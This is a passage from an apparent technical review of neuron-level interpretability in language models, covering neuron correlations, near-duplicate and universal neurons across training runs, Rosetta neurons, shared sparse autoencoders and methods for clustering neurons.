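| Unrelated | Similar | Different detectors, same effect |

In GPT2-medium, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.03, and the largest among 98,304 candidates would be about 0.15, so a cosine of 0.5 is far above chance. But neurons whose input vectors have a low cosine can still respond to the same thing if the stream's components along those vectors vary together, as in the example with the dominant direction.

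Activation correlations can't distinguish the first three rows of the table, and they may miss the last one completely. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, 2022) grouped the units of small fully connected networks in two ways, by how they responded to inputs and by how changes in them affected the output. The two groupings agreed little. These networks were much simpler than language models, but the result is a reason not to assume that neurons with correlated activations have similar effects.

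GPT-2 contains neurons that raise the probability of tokens that represent years and others that lower it. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that suppressing neurons fire far more often when the next token is one they suppress. A promoting and a suppressing neuron could therefore fire in the same contexts and have opposite effects.

Comparing two gated neurons involves three cosines, and the signs of $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ matter only in combination. Two neurons with the same gate vector and cosines of −0.9 for both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ are near-duplicates, but if the cosines are −0.9 and 0.9, their contributions mostly cancel. The vectors can also be misleading about what a neuron detects. Gerstner and Schütze found many neurons whose gate and $w_{\text{in}}$ vectors are nearly at right angles but seem to represent the same concept, a pattern they call double checking.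 Two different neurons could presumably also detect the same concept through different directions.

### Near-duplicate neurons

GPT-2 has a surprising number of neurons that seem to do the same job. One neuron with an output vector twice as long could replace two exact copies, so the copies look like a waste of capacity. Gurnee and colleagues suggest five explanations:

- Training penalised large weights (weight decay), which may reward spreading a computation over several neurons.
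- Training also used dropout, which randomly zeroes values so that the model can't depend on any one of them. But in these models it acted on the output of the MLP block and not on the neurons.
- The copies may have been useful earlier in training and no longer are.
- The neurons may agree on a common feature but also respond to different rare features.
- Each neuron may detect the feature with some independent error, so that their combined output is more accurate.

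Very few neurons had a partner with nearly identical weights, which the researchers take as support for the last two explanations. Neurons that recur across training runs had much more similar partners than other neurons did, so redundancy may be rare in the model as a whole.

Another problem with the weight-decay explanation is that splitting a ReLU neuron into two copies does not reduce the penalty. Suppose the neuron's input and output vectors each have a squared length of 1, for a total penalty of 2. If two copies each produce half the output, their input and output vectors can each have a squared length of 1/2, so the total penalty is still 2. This is only approximately true for GELU, which GPT-2 uses.

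Averaging neurons that represent the same feature would reduce their errors and so track the feature more closely. If each of four neurons equals the feature plus an independent error with a quarter of the feature's variance, any two of them correlate at 0.8. Each neuron correlates with the feature at 0.89, and their average correlates with it at 0.97.

To test whether two neurons respond to different rare features, one can remove every token with the common feature and check what still activates each neuron. Some of the GPT-2 neurons for the same token do differ in this way. For example, neurons for "an" can respond differently to the article, the start of "anagram" and the middle of "gigantism".

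### Neurons that work together without correlating

Two neurons can contribute to the same computation and have a correlation of exactly zero. Place the digits 0 to 9 evenly around a circle, and let one neuron's activation be the cosine of the digit's angle and another's be the sine:

$$a_d = \cos\frac{2\pi d}{10}, \qquad b_d = \sin\frac{2\pi d}{10}$$

If all ten digits are equally common, both neurons have a mean of zero and the products of their activations sum to zero, so $r = 0$. Neither neuron alone identifies the digit, because the cosine is the same for 1 and 9 and the sine is the same for 1 and 4. Together they determine the angle, and therefore the digit.

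The zero correlation depends on the mix of digits. In a text containing only the digits 1, 2 and 3 in equal numbers, the same neurons correlate at −0.83. Other measures can detect the relationship even when all ten digits are equally common. The neurons' mutual information is then 1.52 bits, compared with the 3.32 bits needed to identify the digit. The absolute values of their activations also correlate, at about 0.61, if digits make up 1% of the text and both neurons are at zero elsewhere.

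Llama 3.1 8B has neurons of this general kind. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how the model answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. It first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. To locate the sum, they learned a small subspace of the residual stream such that copying its contents from one prompt to another would change the second prompt's answer to match the first prompt's sum. They then selected the neurons in layer 18 whose output vectors lay largely in that subspace, which were 28 out of 14,336.

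| Task | Unchanged | The 28 set to zero | All others in layer 18 set to zero | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

The activations of the 28 neurons rise and fall periodically as the sum increases, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Neurons with the same period have output vectors in the same plane of the residual stream. Each neuron adds its vector, scaled by its activation, and the total points at an angle that represents the sum. For "four hours after 18:00", the total from the period-5 neurons points at the angle for 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5.

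If the activations were exact cosines and the sums were spread evenly over 0 to 99, neurons with different periods would be uncorrelated. Two neurons with the same period would have a correlation equal to the cosine of the angle between their peaks, which can be anything from −1 to 1. A search for strong positive correlations would therefore not group these neurons together, even though they compute one sum.

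The two period-2 neurons also show why output vectors and activations have to be interpreted together. Within the subspace for the sum, the cosine between their output vectors is 0.997. But one neuron's activation is always negative, so the two push the residual stream in opposite directions, one for odd sums and the other for even sums.

About 17 of the 28 neurons take one number mainly through the gate and the other mainly through $w_{\text{in}}$. If a neuron kept the two completely separate, its activation might not correlate with a number it needs as input. For example, if the gate depends only on the hour, and the $w_{\text{in}}$ value depends only on the number of hours to add and averages zero, their product does not correlate with any neuron that encodes only the hour.

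Feucht and colleagues set the cutoff by eye when selecting neurons, and they think it excluded some with long periods. When only the 28 selected neurons remained active in the layer, most of the new errors came from adding two large numbers.

### Encoded information and used information

Two neurons may correlate because both encode the same property of the text, even if the model uses only one of them, or neither, for that property. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) tested whether the neurons that encode a property are the ones the model uses, in a multilingual version of BERT. Their "neurons" are the 768 residual dimensions at each layer. They made several rankings of the dimensions by how well they encode properties such as tense or gender, then changed the top-ranked dimensions to see whether the predicted word changed.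 The ranking whose top few dimensions best predicted the property was worse than the others at finding dimensions that the model used.

The size of the effect depended heavily on the kind of change. In most tests, about 400 of the 768 dimensions in layer 2 could be set to zero without changing the output. Shifting 50 dimensions chosen for Spanish gender from their average for one gender towards their average for the other produced the wrong word 49% of the time, and 37% of all predictions were the right word in the wrong gender. Setting the same dimensions to zero produced only 1% errors. The shift shows that changing these dimensions can control the output, but it is weaker evidence that the model depends on them at their normal values, because it moved the top-ranked dimension by eight times the distance between the two averages.

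### Ablating one neuron and watching the other

To test whether neuron A affects neuron B, an analyst can ablate A and record B's activations on the same text. If B's activations change, A affects B on those tokens. If A is in an earlier layer than B, ablating B can't change A, so there is no need to test the reverse.

Even if A affects B, a shared input may cause most of their correlation. To check, one can correlate A's original activations with B's activations from the run in which A was held at its mean. Suppose B's pre-activation is 0.4 times A's activation plus a remainder, where A and the remainder both have variance 1 and correlate at 0.3 because of a shared input. The original correlation between A's activation and B's pre-activation is 0.59. When B's pre-activation is instead taken from the run with A held at its mean, its correlation with A's original activation is 0.30, which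 is the part that doesn't pass through A.

A can also affect B by changing the length of the residual stream, even if it adds nothing along B's input vector. If ablating A makes the stream 5% shorter, the unchanged parts of the stream contribute about 5% more to every pre-activation in the next layer after normalisation. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, measured a similar effect on the output of GPT-2 small. They held final-layer neurons at their means, once letting the final normalisation adjust and once keeping its scale fixed. For 100 random neurons, the two versions changed prediction error by about the same amount. For six neurons that regulate the model's confidence, the change was much smaller with the scale fixed. The same control works for a pair of neurons if the normalisation scale before B is kept at its original value when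 A is ablated.

Neuron A may matter even if ablating it has no effect, because other neurons may supply the same signal. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make it predict a word starting with a vowel after "an". They switched off nearly all the other neurons in those six layers and then removed the six in different combinations. They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when the model's predictions are unchanged. It was 0.06 with all six present and stayed between 0.06 and 0.07 when any one was removed. Removing one particular pair raised it to 0.65, and removing a third neuron as well raised it to 2.20. Redundancy varies between groups, though. In a group involved in copying names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

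Later parts of the model can also compensate for an ablation, which researchers call self-repair. Suppose A adds 2 to a word's logit, bringing it to 4, and a later neuron B subtracts half of the logit, leaving 2. Without A, the logit reaches only 2, and B subtracts 1, leaving 1. Ablating A therefore changes the output by 1, although A contributed 2. Recording B reveals the compensation, and holding B at its original activation while ablating A recovers the full effect of 2.

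## Finding the same neuron in independently trained models

Training starts from random weights, so some of what an analyst finds in a model may be an accident of one training run. To check, the analyst can run a separately trained model on the same text and look for neurons that fire on the same tokens. Neuron 500 in one model has no particular relation to neuron 500 in the other, so the analyst has to match neurons by comparing their activations.

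### Excess correlation

Gurnee and colleagues built on earlier searches for common neurons, including *Convergent Learning* by Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) and a study of translation models by Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018). According to Gurnee's group, earlier studies, mostly of vision models, gave mixed results on whether separately trained networks learn similar representations. Li's group found that such networks learn the same low-dimensional subspaces but not the same individual directions within them.

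They compared five copies of GPT2-medium, labelled a to e, that differed only in their random starting point. For each neuron $i$ in copy a, they found its highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other copies, over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted its highest correlation under the rotation baseline, which uses random mixtures of a layer's neurons, and averaged over the other copies:

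$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\left(\max_{j\in N(m)} r_{ij} - \max_{j\in N_R(m)} \bar r_{ij}\right)$$

$M$ is the set of four other copies, $N(m)$ is the set of neurons in copy $m$, and $N_R(m)$ is the set of mixtures. Suppose a neuron's best correlations with neurons in the four copies are 0.80, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.80, and its best correlations with the mixtures are 0.20, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15. The differences are 0.60, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.65, and the excess correlation is their average, 0.60.

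The researchers called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they acknowledged that no threshold is principled. They repeated the experiment on GPT2-small and Pythia-160M.

| Model | Neurons | Reported universal share | Approximate number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT2-small | 36,864 | 4.16% | 1,530 |
| GPT2-medium | 98,304 | 1.23% | 1,253 |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.26% | 460 |

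The count of 1,253 for GPT2-medium is exact, and is 1.27% of its neurons rather than 1.23%. The copies have the same architecture and training data, which makes matches easier to find. Models that differ in more than their starting point would probably have fewer universal neurons by this criterion.

Model size alone doesn't explain why GPT2-small has a higher share of universal neurons than both GPT2-medium and Pythia-160M. One explanation the researchers offer is that universality declines with size, but Pythia-160M has exactly as many neurons as GPT2-small and less than a third of its share. Pythia-160M also differs from GPT2-small in its training text, its way of encoding position and its lack of dropout. None of these differences alone explains both low shares either, because GPT2-medium is the same as GPT2-small in all three respects.

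A neuron's correlation with its best match varied little from copy to copy. The highest and lowest of these correlations differed by only 0.049 on average, and by 0.105 for universal neurons. So whether a neuron recurs seems to depend mostly on the neuron rather than on the copy it is compared with. Best matches also tended to be at similar depths, which suggests that neurons specialise by layer.

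### What universal neurons have in common

Universal neurons usually have a larger negative input bias than other neurons in the same layer, so their pre-activations are negative on most tokens and they rarely fire. When they do fire, the values can be very large, which gives their pre-activations high skew and kurtosis, while those of other neurons are usually close to Gaussian. Universal neurons also tend to have larger weights. Training penalised large weights, so Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons are important.

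Some of the difference in skew and kurtosis may come from the measure itself. A neuron that follows a direction along which the whole layer varies strongly will correlate well with many random mixtures, so subtracting the baseline lowers its score a lot. A neuron that fires on one token in a thousand usually has little effect on a mixture, so its baseline is low. If both kinds of neuron have a best match of 0.7, but the best mixtures reach 0.35 for the first and 0.05 for the second, their excess correlations are 0.35 and 0.65, and only the second counts as universal. Comparing the best correlations without subtracting the baseline would help show how much of the difference remains.

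At the other extreme, neurons that fire on nearly every token have low excess correlations. Almost all of them have input and output vectors that point in nearly opposite directions, and most are in the first quarter of the network. The researchers do not explain this pattern.

They inspected many universal neurons by hand and then used their automated tests to sort them into families.

| Family | What the neurons respond to | Where they are most common |
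| --- | --- | --- |
| Single token | One word or part of a word | First two layers |
| Alphabet | One letter, and less strongly tokens that begin with it | A subclass of the single-token neurons |
| Previous token | A property of the token before | Layers 4 to 6 |
| Position | Distance from the start of the sequence | First three layers |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms | No particular depth |
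| Meaning | Topics and contexts, such as medical abstracts or places in Japan | Not reported |

The researchers found universal alphabet neurons for 18 of the 26 letters. Single-token neurons are somewhat surprising, because the embedding already identifies the token. The researchers suggest that the model uses these neurons to extend the embedding with information about tokens that doesn't fit in it. The last family is probably incomplete, because their topic labels were rough and the tests missed many neurons that they could interpret by eye.

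In later layers, almost all the universal neurons have a clear effect on the vocabulary. The researchers measured this by the kurtosis of a neuron's effects on the logits, which is high if the neuron strongly affects only a few tokens. The skew of these effects is positive if the neuron promotes those tokens and negative if it suppresses them. Other neurons split the vocabulary into two groups, for example by promoting tokens that start with a space and suppressing the rest.

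Promoting neurons become more common from about halfway through the network, and suppressing neurons become much more common at the very end. This pattern appeared in all five copies of GPT2-medium and, with little change, in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. This is a weaker kind of universality because it shows that a role recurs without matching individual neurons across models. But analysts need only the weights to check for it, so they can do so even in a model that was trained only once. GPT2-small also has a pair of neurons with opposite effects on the model's confidence, like the pair in GPT2-medium described earlier.

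### When universal neurons appear in training

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, used 5 million tokens to measure excess correlation in five copies of GPT-2 small at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through training. The share of universal neurons grew slowly at every threshold they tried.

| Training steps | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
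| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

The share depends much more on the threshold than on the stage of training. At 300,000 steps, lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 multiplies the share by almost five. The first measurement came a quarter of the way through training, when the share was already 83% of its later value, so the study doesn't cover the period when most of these neurons emerged.

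The shares at 0.5 are not directly comparable with the 4.16% in the earlier study of GPT2-small. Nandan and colleagues applied the threshold to each pair of copies separately and then averaged the shares, whereas the earlier study averaged each neuron's excess correlations and then applied the threshold. A neuron with excess correlations of 0.7, 0.55, 0.4 and 0.3 averages 0.49, so it would not be universal in the earlier study, but it would count in two of Nandan and colleagues' four comparisons.

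More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint. The rate was above 90% in the last two layers and lowest in the early middle ones. Universal neurons made up 4.74% of all neurons at the first checkpoint and 5.56% at the second, so between 15% and 32% of those at the second must have been new.

Nandan and colleagues also tested whether universal neurons affect the output by setting them all to zero. This changed the model's predictions substantially, with the largest effect in the first layer. They report that setting all the non-universal neurons to zero changed the predictions very little, and they conclude that universal neurons are core components of the model.

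This comparison is hard to accept as described. Universal neurons are only about 5% of the total (roughly 2,000 of 36,864), so the control would have switched off the other 95% with almost no effect. By contrast, when Kong and colleagues zeroed only the negative pre-activations of 40% of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, its average on general benchmarks fell by ten points. Nandan and colleagues don't mention a control group of the same size as the universal set. A better control would be the same number of non-universal neurons from the same layers. Their output vectors would also need to be of similar length, because universal neurons have larger weights and removing them may therefore do more damage.

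### Best match, mutual match and one-to-one matching

Excess correlation lets several neurons in one model match the same neuron in another. Other matching rules don't, and the choice of rule can change the result. Suppose model A's neurons A1 and A2 have these correlations with model B's neurons B1 and B2:

| | B1 | B2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

If each neuron in A is matched to its most correlated neuron in B, both A1 and A2 match B1. If the match has to be mutual, A1 and B1 form the only pair, because B1's best match is A1. The one-to-one assignment that maximises total correlation pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65, compared with 1.00 for the other possible assignment.

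One-to-one assignment is useful for combining two models by averaging their weights, because averaging requires each neuron to be matched with one in the other model. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) develops methods for aligning and merging separately trained networks in this way. But assignment also pairs neurons that have no real counterpart, so it is a poor way to count shared neurons.

Mutual matching leaves out such neurons more often and also reduces double counting. If model A has three near-duplicates of a neuron and model B has one, all three could have a high excess correlation, but only one can be in a mutual pair.

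Two neurons can be each other's best match and still be weakly correlated. Suppose two models have $n$ neurons each and all the correlations between them are independent random numbers. A pair is a mutual best match if its correlation is the largest of the $2n-1$ entries in its row and column, which has probability $1/(2n-1)$. With $n^2$ pairs, there would be about $n/2$ mutual matches by chance. Correlations between real neurons aren't independent, so the number of chance matches could be very different, and researchers have to measure it with a null baseline.

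### Rosetta neurons and model size

Dravid and colleagues call two neurons in different models Rosetta neurons if each is the other's best match. They searched for them across four families of language models (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5), pairing models of similar size from different families. The models ranged from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, and from roughly 40,000 to 2 million neurons. This was a harder test than comparing copies of a model trained from different starting points, because the families differ in architecture, training data and sometimes tokenizer. When the tokenizers differed, Dravid and colleagues averaged activations between the token boundaries that both tokenizers share.

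The number of matches grew more slowly than the number of neurons. The researchers fitted the power law

$$|\mathcal R| = c\,x^{\alpha}$$

where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of matches and $x$ is the average number of neurons in the two models. The exponent $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7 for every combination of families. With an exponent of 0.6, ten times as many neurons give $10^{0.6} \approx 4$ times as many matches, so the share of neurons with a match falls to $4/10 = 0.4$ times its previous value. Over the full range, from 40,000 to 2 million neurons, the number of matches would grow about tenfold and the share would fall to about a fifth.

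They tested whether the matching procedure could produce this growth by itself. When they shuffled the positions of one model's activations, only 20 to 100 matches remained, and the number did not grow consistently with model size. Untrained networks also had very few matches and no such trend. The shuffled counts are far below the $n/2$ expected for independent correlations. A likely reason is that neurons within a model are correlated and differ greatly in how heavy-tailed they are, so the same few neurons may be the best chance match for many others.

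The exponents also stayed in a narrow range when the researchers relaxed the rule so that each neuron only had to be among the other's top few matches. When they required a neuron to have matches in two other families, the count still grew more slowly than the number of neurons. The power law fitted each set of counts closely, with $R^2$ around 0.99, but each set covers only three to six model sizes, so another slowly growing curve might fit just as well. The falling share of matched neurons is therefore better established than the exact formula.

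The GPT-2 results from the earlier study don't follow this power law. GPT2-medium has 2.7 times as many neurons as GPT2-small, so an exponent of 0.6 predicts about 1.8 times as many shared neurons, but the number of universal neurons fell from about 1,530 to 1,253. This doesn't contradict the Rosetta neuron result, because the criteria differ. Rosetta neurons must match mutually, at any level of correlation, whereas universal neurons must have a large excess correlation, whether or not the match is mutual.

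### Why the share might fall

Dravid and colleagues explain the falling share with a mathematical model of superposition in which features compete for neurons. They rank features by importance, meaning how much each helps prediction, and assume that the importance of the feature at rank $r$ is proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$. Each feature has an isolation $s_r$, which measures how far one neuron is devoted to it. To calculate it, they take the neuron most devoted to the feature and divide the variance that comes from the feature by the variance that comes from everything else. The best allocation for a network of $N$ neurons maximises

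$$\sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. Because of the logarithm, isolating a badly mixed feature a little more helps more than purifying one that is already clean. At the optimum, a little more isolation is worth the same for every feature that has any. This means that $r^{-\beta}/(1+s_r)$ is constant, and so

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad\text{for } r < r_0$$

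Features beyond rank $r_0$ have no isolation and exist only in mixtures. For large networks, the budget makes both $r_0$ and the number of features above any fixed level of isolation grow as $N^{1/\beta}$. A growth exponent of 0.6 corresponds to $\beta \approx 1.67$.

Isolation also determines how well neurons match across models. If two models isolate a feature equally, and whatever else their neurons for it respond to is unrelated, those neurons correlate at $s_r/(1+s_r)$. For $\beta = 2$ and $r_0 = 100$, the feature at rank 50 has an isolation of 3, so its neurons correlate at 0.75, while the neurons for the feature at rank 90 correlate at only 0.19. With four times as many neurons, $r_0$ doubles to 200, and the two correlations rise to 0.94 and 0.80. Larger models share more features, and their neurons for the features that smaller models already shared match more closely.

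This model explains why growth might be slower than proportional, but the measured exponent is weak evidence for it. The researchers did not measure $\beta$ independently, and for any exponent between 0 and 1, there is a value of $\beta$ above 1 that fits. Their simulations recovered the predicted exponents, but they had built the predicted isolations into the simulated neurons. The simulations therefore show that mutual matching can detect isolated features, but they don't show that trained networks allocate their neurons this way.

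### Do shared neurons become more selective?

The model also predicts that shared neurons become more selective as networks grow, which is easier to test. Dravid and colleagues computed the kurtosis of each neuron's effects across the vocabulary. The average rose with network size for Rosetta neurons in Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, but stayed close to 3 for other neurons. They had selected the neurons by their activations and computed kurtosis from their weights, so the result isn't simply a consequence of the selection.

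Depth is a possible confounder. Neurons with a strong effect on particular words are more common in the second half of a network, so the average could change if the matches occur at different depths. Dravid and colleagues found no consistent trend in depth, and the Rosetta neurons of Pythia-6.9B were concentrated in early layers. Comparing neurons within the same layer, as Gurnee and colleagues did, would still be a stronger test.

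Rosetta neurons in larger models also responded more often to code and mathematics. For each neuron, the researchers took the 20 passages that activated it most and compared how often each type of document appeared among them with how often it appeared in the corpus. Code and mathematics became more overrepresented as Pythia models grew, while general prose and conversation declined. Random samples of other neurons showed no similar shift. All the Pythia models were trained on the same mix and amount of text, so the shift did not come from larger models seeing more code.

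In the data-filtering test described earlier, the researchers used one JavaScript neuron of each kind to select functions from a collection of code. They then continued training GPT2-1.5B on each selection, with the same number of tokens each time, and measured its perplexity on other JavaScript functions.

| Training data | F1 of the selection | Perplexity on JavaScript |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 6.73 |
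| Random functions | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Chosen by the non-Rosetta neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Chosen by the Rosetta neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| All JavaScript | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The Rosetta neuron's selection was almost as useful as a perfect one. But the other neuron's selection, with an F1 barely above chance, still gave 62% of the improvement that JavaScript gave over random code. Code in related languages may help a model learn JavaScript, so perplexity measures the neuron's selectivity less directly than F1 does.

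### Real features, or the wrong unit of analysis?

The results have two main interpretations. One is that training recovers real features of language, and a neuron recurs when it is devoted mainly to one such feature. This is supported by the fact that shared neurons fire rarely, fall into clear families and have selective outputs. The other is that single neurons are the wrong unit for studying most of what a network does. Gurnee and colleagues take their finding that only 1 to 5% of neurons recur as further evidence for this view.

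It is unclear whether the neurons without a close match carry features particular to one model, the same features in different mixtures, or some of each. Suppose two unrelated features have equal variance. Model A has one neuron for each, and model B has one neuron for their sum and another for their difference. The models contain the same information, but no neuron in A correlates with one in B at more than 0.71. If there are 100 such features, with one neuron for each in A and random mixtures of them across 100 neurons in B, the best correlation for a typical neuron in A is only about 0.25.

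In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) analyze mathematically when training must give each feature its own neuron. They assume that $n$ hidden variables generate the data and that the probability of each label depends on $n'$ independent combinations of them. A network with $m$ neurons in its last hidden layer learns to predict the labels. They prove what the best possible solutions look like under different conditions.

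| Conditions | Best solution |
| --- | --- |
| $m$ is at least $n'$ | The part of the activations that affects the output is a linear mixture of the variables |
| $m = n = n'$, each label gives the variables independent exponential distributions, activations can't be negative, and training favours small ones | Each neuron encodes exactly one variable |
| $m$ is less than $n'$ | The activations are generally a nonlinear distortion of the variables |
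| $m$ is at least $n'$, few variables are active at once, and no two such sets of values look the same to the output | The activations are a linear mixture from which a sparse method can recover every variable |

In the second case, two separately trained networks would have the same neurons apart from order and scale. Pearson correlation ignores scale, so every neuron would have a perfect match. In the first case, each run can produce a different mixture, so few neurons may have good matches even though both networks contain all the relevant variables.

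Their experiments on synthetic data support this distinction. When the network had as many neurons as variables, every version recovered the variables almost perfectly, up to linear mixing. Only networks with a ReLU that were trained on sparse, non-negative variables gave each variable its own neuron.

The second case requires exactly as many neurons as variables, but language models probably represent many more features than they have neurons, so the theorem can't explain why some of their neurons recur. In Dravid and colleagues' model, important features can have nearly dedicated neurons while the rest share neurons. The fourth case allows more variables than neurons, and Zhou and Klindt offer it to explain why sparse autoencoders succeed. It suggests comparing the features that these autoencoders recover instead of comparing neurons.

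In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one sparse autoencoder on four models at once. The models (Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3) have about a billion parameters each and use different tokenizers. Each model has its own encoder, which converts its residual stream into feature activations, and its own decoder, which converts them back, but all four share the same feature numbering. During training, the active features for each piece of text are selected using all four models jointly half of the time, and using one randomly selected model the other half. Each decoder is also trained to reconstruct its model's activations from the other models' feature activations.

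When the shared autoencoder selected features separately for each model, the median feature had a correlation of 0.785 between models. This was 1.8 times the figure for separately trained autoencoders whose features were matched after training, which implies about 0.44 for the latter. The shared autoencoder explained 96.6% as much variance as autoencoders dedicated to single models. So the models have much more in common than comparing their raw coordinates might suggest.

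However, training directly rewards agreement between the models, so the correlation of 0.785 doesn't show how similar their features would be without that pressure. The correlation of 0.44 may reflect differences between the autoencoders rather than between the language models, because even two autoencoders trained on the same model can learn different features. All of these features come from the residual stream at about 85% of the models' depth, so they don't show how much individual MLP neurons have in common.

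Ognev and colleagues also tested whether the features mean the same thing in every model, which their training did not directly reward. They wrote a description of each feature and scored how well it distinguished the text that activates the feature. Only about 17% of the descriptions they evaluated scored at least 0.9 in one or more models. Those descriptions averaged 0.85 across all four models.

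The features' effects on the output were less consistent. The researchers scored how strongly each feature was related to the model's input and to its output. Between models, the correlation was 0.52 for the input scores and 0.48 for the output scores. Two models can therefore have a feature that responds to similar text but affects their predictions differently.

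## Finding groups of neurons inside one model

Most neurons have no close match in other models, which may mean that single neurons are too small a unit to study. Researchers also look for groups of neurons that work together within one model. They usually start with a matrix of associations between pairs of neurons, then use an algorithm to divide the neurons into groups. The algorithm will return groups even if the model has none, and the analyst's settings largely determine the size of the groups.

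### Sign, threshold and chaining

The analyst first has to decide whether two neurons with a correlation of −0.6 belong in the same group. For gated models, it makes more sense to use the absolute value of the correlation, because the sign of a gated neuron's activations is partly an accident of training. A group may then contain negatively correlated neurons, and the analyst has to flip the sign of some neurons' activations before averaging, or they will cancel. For ungated neurons, signed correlations group neurons whose activations rise on the same tokens.

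The simplest way to form groups is to link every pair of neurons whose correlation exceeds a threshold, and to put two neurons in the same group if a path of links connects them. This can group unrelated neurons together. Suppose there are eleven independent features with equal variance and ten neurons. Neuron 1's activation is the sum of features 1 and 2, neuron 2's is the sum of features 2 and 3, and so on. Neighbouring neurons share one of their two features, so they correlate at 0.5, and all other pairs correlate at zero. A threshold of 0.4 puts all ten neurons in one group, even though neurons 1 and 10 are unrelated, while a threshold of 0.6 leaves each neuron in its own group. Polysemantic neurons are likely to form chains like this one.

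If the threshold is very low, chance correlations alone can link neurons into a chain. When links are random and each neuron has two on average, about 80% of the neurons end up in one connected group. For the 98,304 neurons of GPT2-medium, this happens when only one pair in 49,000 passes the threshold. With the 107,000 effective tokens of the earlier example, pairs of unrelated neurons pass at that rate when the threshold is an absolute correlation of about 0.013.

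### Linkage and resolution

Hierarchical clustering can reduce chaining, depending on how the analyst defines the distance between clusters. It starts with each neuron in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, where the distance between two neurons is $1-r$ or $1-|r|$. Single linkage uses the distance between the closest pair of neurons, which produces the same chains as the threshold. Complete linkage uses the most distant pair, and average linkage uses the mean distance over all pairs.

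In the example, neurons 1 and 2 are at distance 0.5, and so are neurons 3 and 4. The four distances between these two clusters are 1, 1, 0.5 and 1, which average 0.875. If the analyst stops merging at 0.7, average linkage returns pairs of neurons instead of one long chain. It could equally have paired 2 with 3 and 4 with 5, because tiny differences in the measured correlations determine the pairs.

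Community detection treats the neurons as nodes in a graph and looks for groups with strong links inside them. One common score for a division into groups, the Constant Potts Model, is

$$Q = \sum_c \left[W_c - \gamma\,\frac{n_c(n_c-1)}{2}\right]$$

where $W_c$ is the total weight of the links inside group $c$, $n_c$ is its number of neurons, and $\gamma$ is the resolution. A group raises the score only if the average weight over all its pairs is greater than $\gamma$, counting missing links as zero. The Leiden algorithm searches for a division with a high score by moving neurons between groups.

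A higher resolution $\gamma$ gives smaller groups. For a long chain of neurons in which neighbours have a link of 0.5, the best group size is about $1/\sqrt\gamma$, which is about ten neurons at a resolution of 0.01 and about three at 0.1. The chain has no natural groups of either size, so the sizes come entirely from the choice of resolution.

Most of these methods also put each neuron in exactly one group. In the chain, there is good reason to group each neuron, except those at the ends, with both of its neighbours. One remedy is to run the algorithm at several resolutions and keep all the groups, so that a neuron can belong to different groups at different resolutions. Other methods allow overlapping groups directly, but they have more settings to choose.

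### Checking whether the groups are stable

To find out which groups depend on the particular text, the analyst can resample the documents and repeat the clustering. The program can divide the documents into, say, 20 batches and store one matrix of cross-products for each batch, since storing one for every document would take too much space. The 20 matrices take about 1.3 GB for one layer of GPT2-medium. Each resample draws 20 batches with replacement and merges their statistics.

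The adjusted Rand index measures how well two divisions agree about which pairs of neurons belong together. It is 1 if the divisions are identical and averages 0 if they agree only by chance. Recording how often each pair of neurons falls in the same group is also useful. In the chain, a neuron would be grouped with its left neighbour in some resamples and its right neighbour in others, which would show that the boundary between the groups is arbitrary.

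A stable group can still be an artefact. For example, twenty neurons that have extreme values at the first token of every sequence will form a group in every resample. Running the same clustering on a matrix computed from shuffled documents shows which groups come from position or from the algorithm.

### Redundant units in BERT and XLNet

Researchers first clustered neurons to look for redundancy. *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) studied BERT and XLNet, two language models of similar size. It used "neuron" to mean one coordinate of a layer's output, which is a residual dimension. Each model has 768 of these at the embedding and after each of 12 layers, or 9,984 in total.

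They clustered these units by $1-|r|$ with average linkage and kept one random unit from each cluster. They then trained simple classifiers on the kept units for four tasks about single words, such as identifying parts of speech, and seven about whole sentences, such as judging sentiment. They reported that with a distance threshold of 0.7, they could drop 85% of BERT's units and 92% of XLNet's without losing accuracy, and took this as evidence that XLNet is more redundant.

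The two percentages aren't comparable because BERT's covers all eleven tasks and XLNet's covers only the four word-level ones. On the same tasks, the models are almost identical.

| Model | Units kept, four word-level tasks | Share dropped | Units kept, all eleven tasks | Share dropped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 792 | 92% | 1,488 | 85% |
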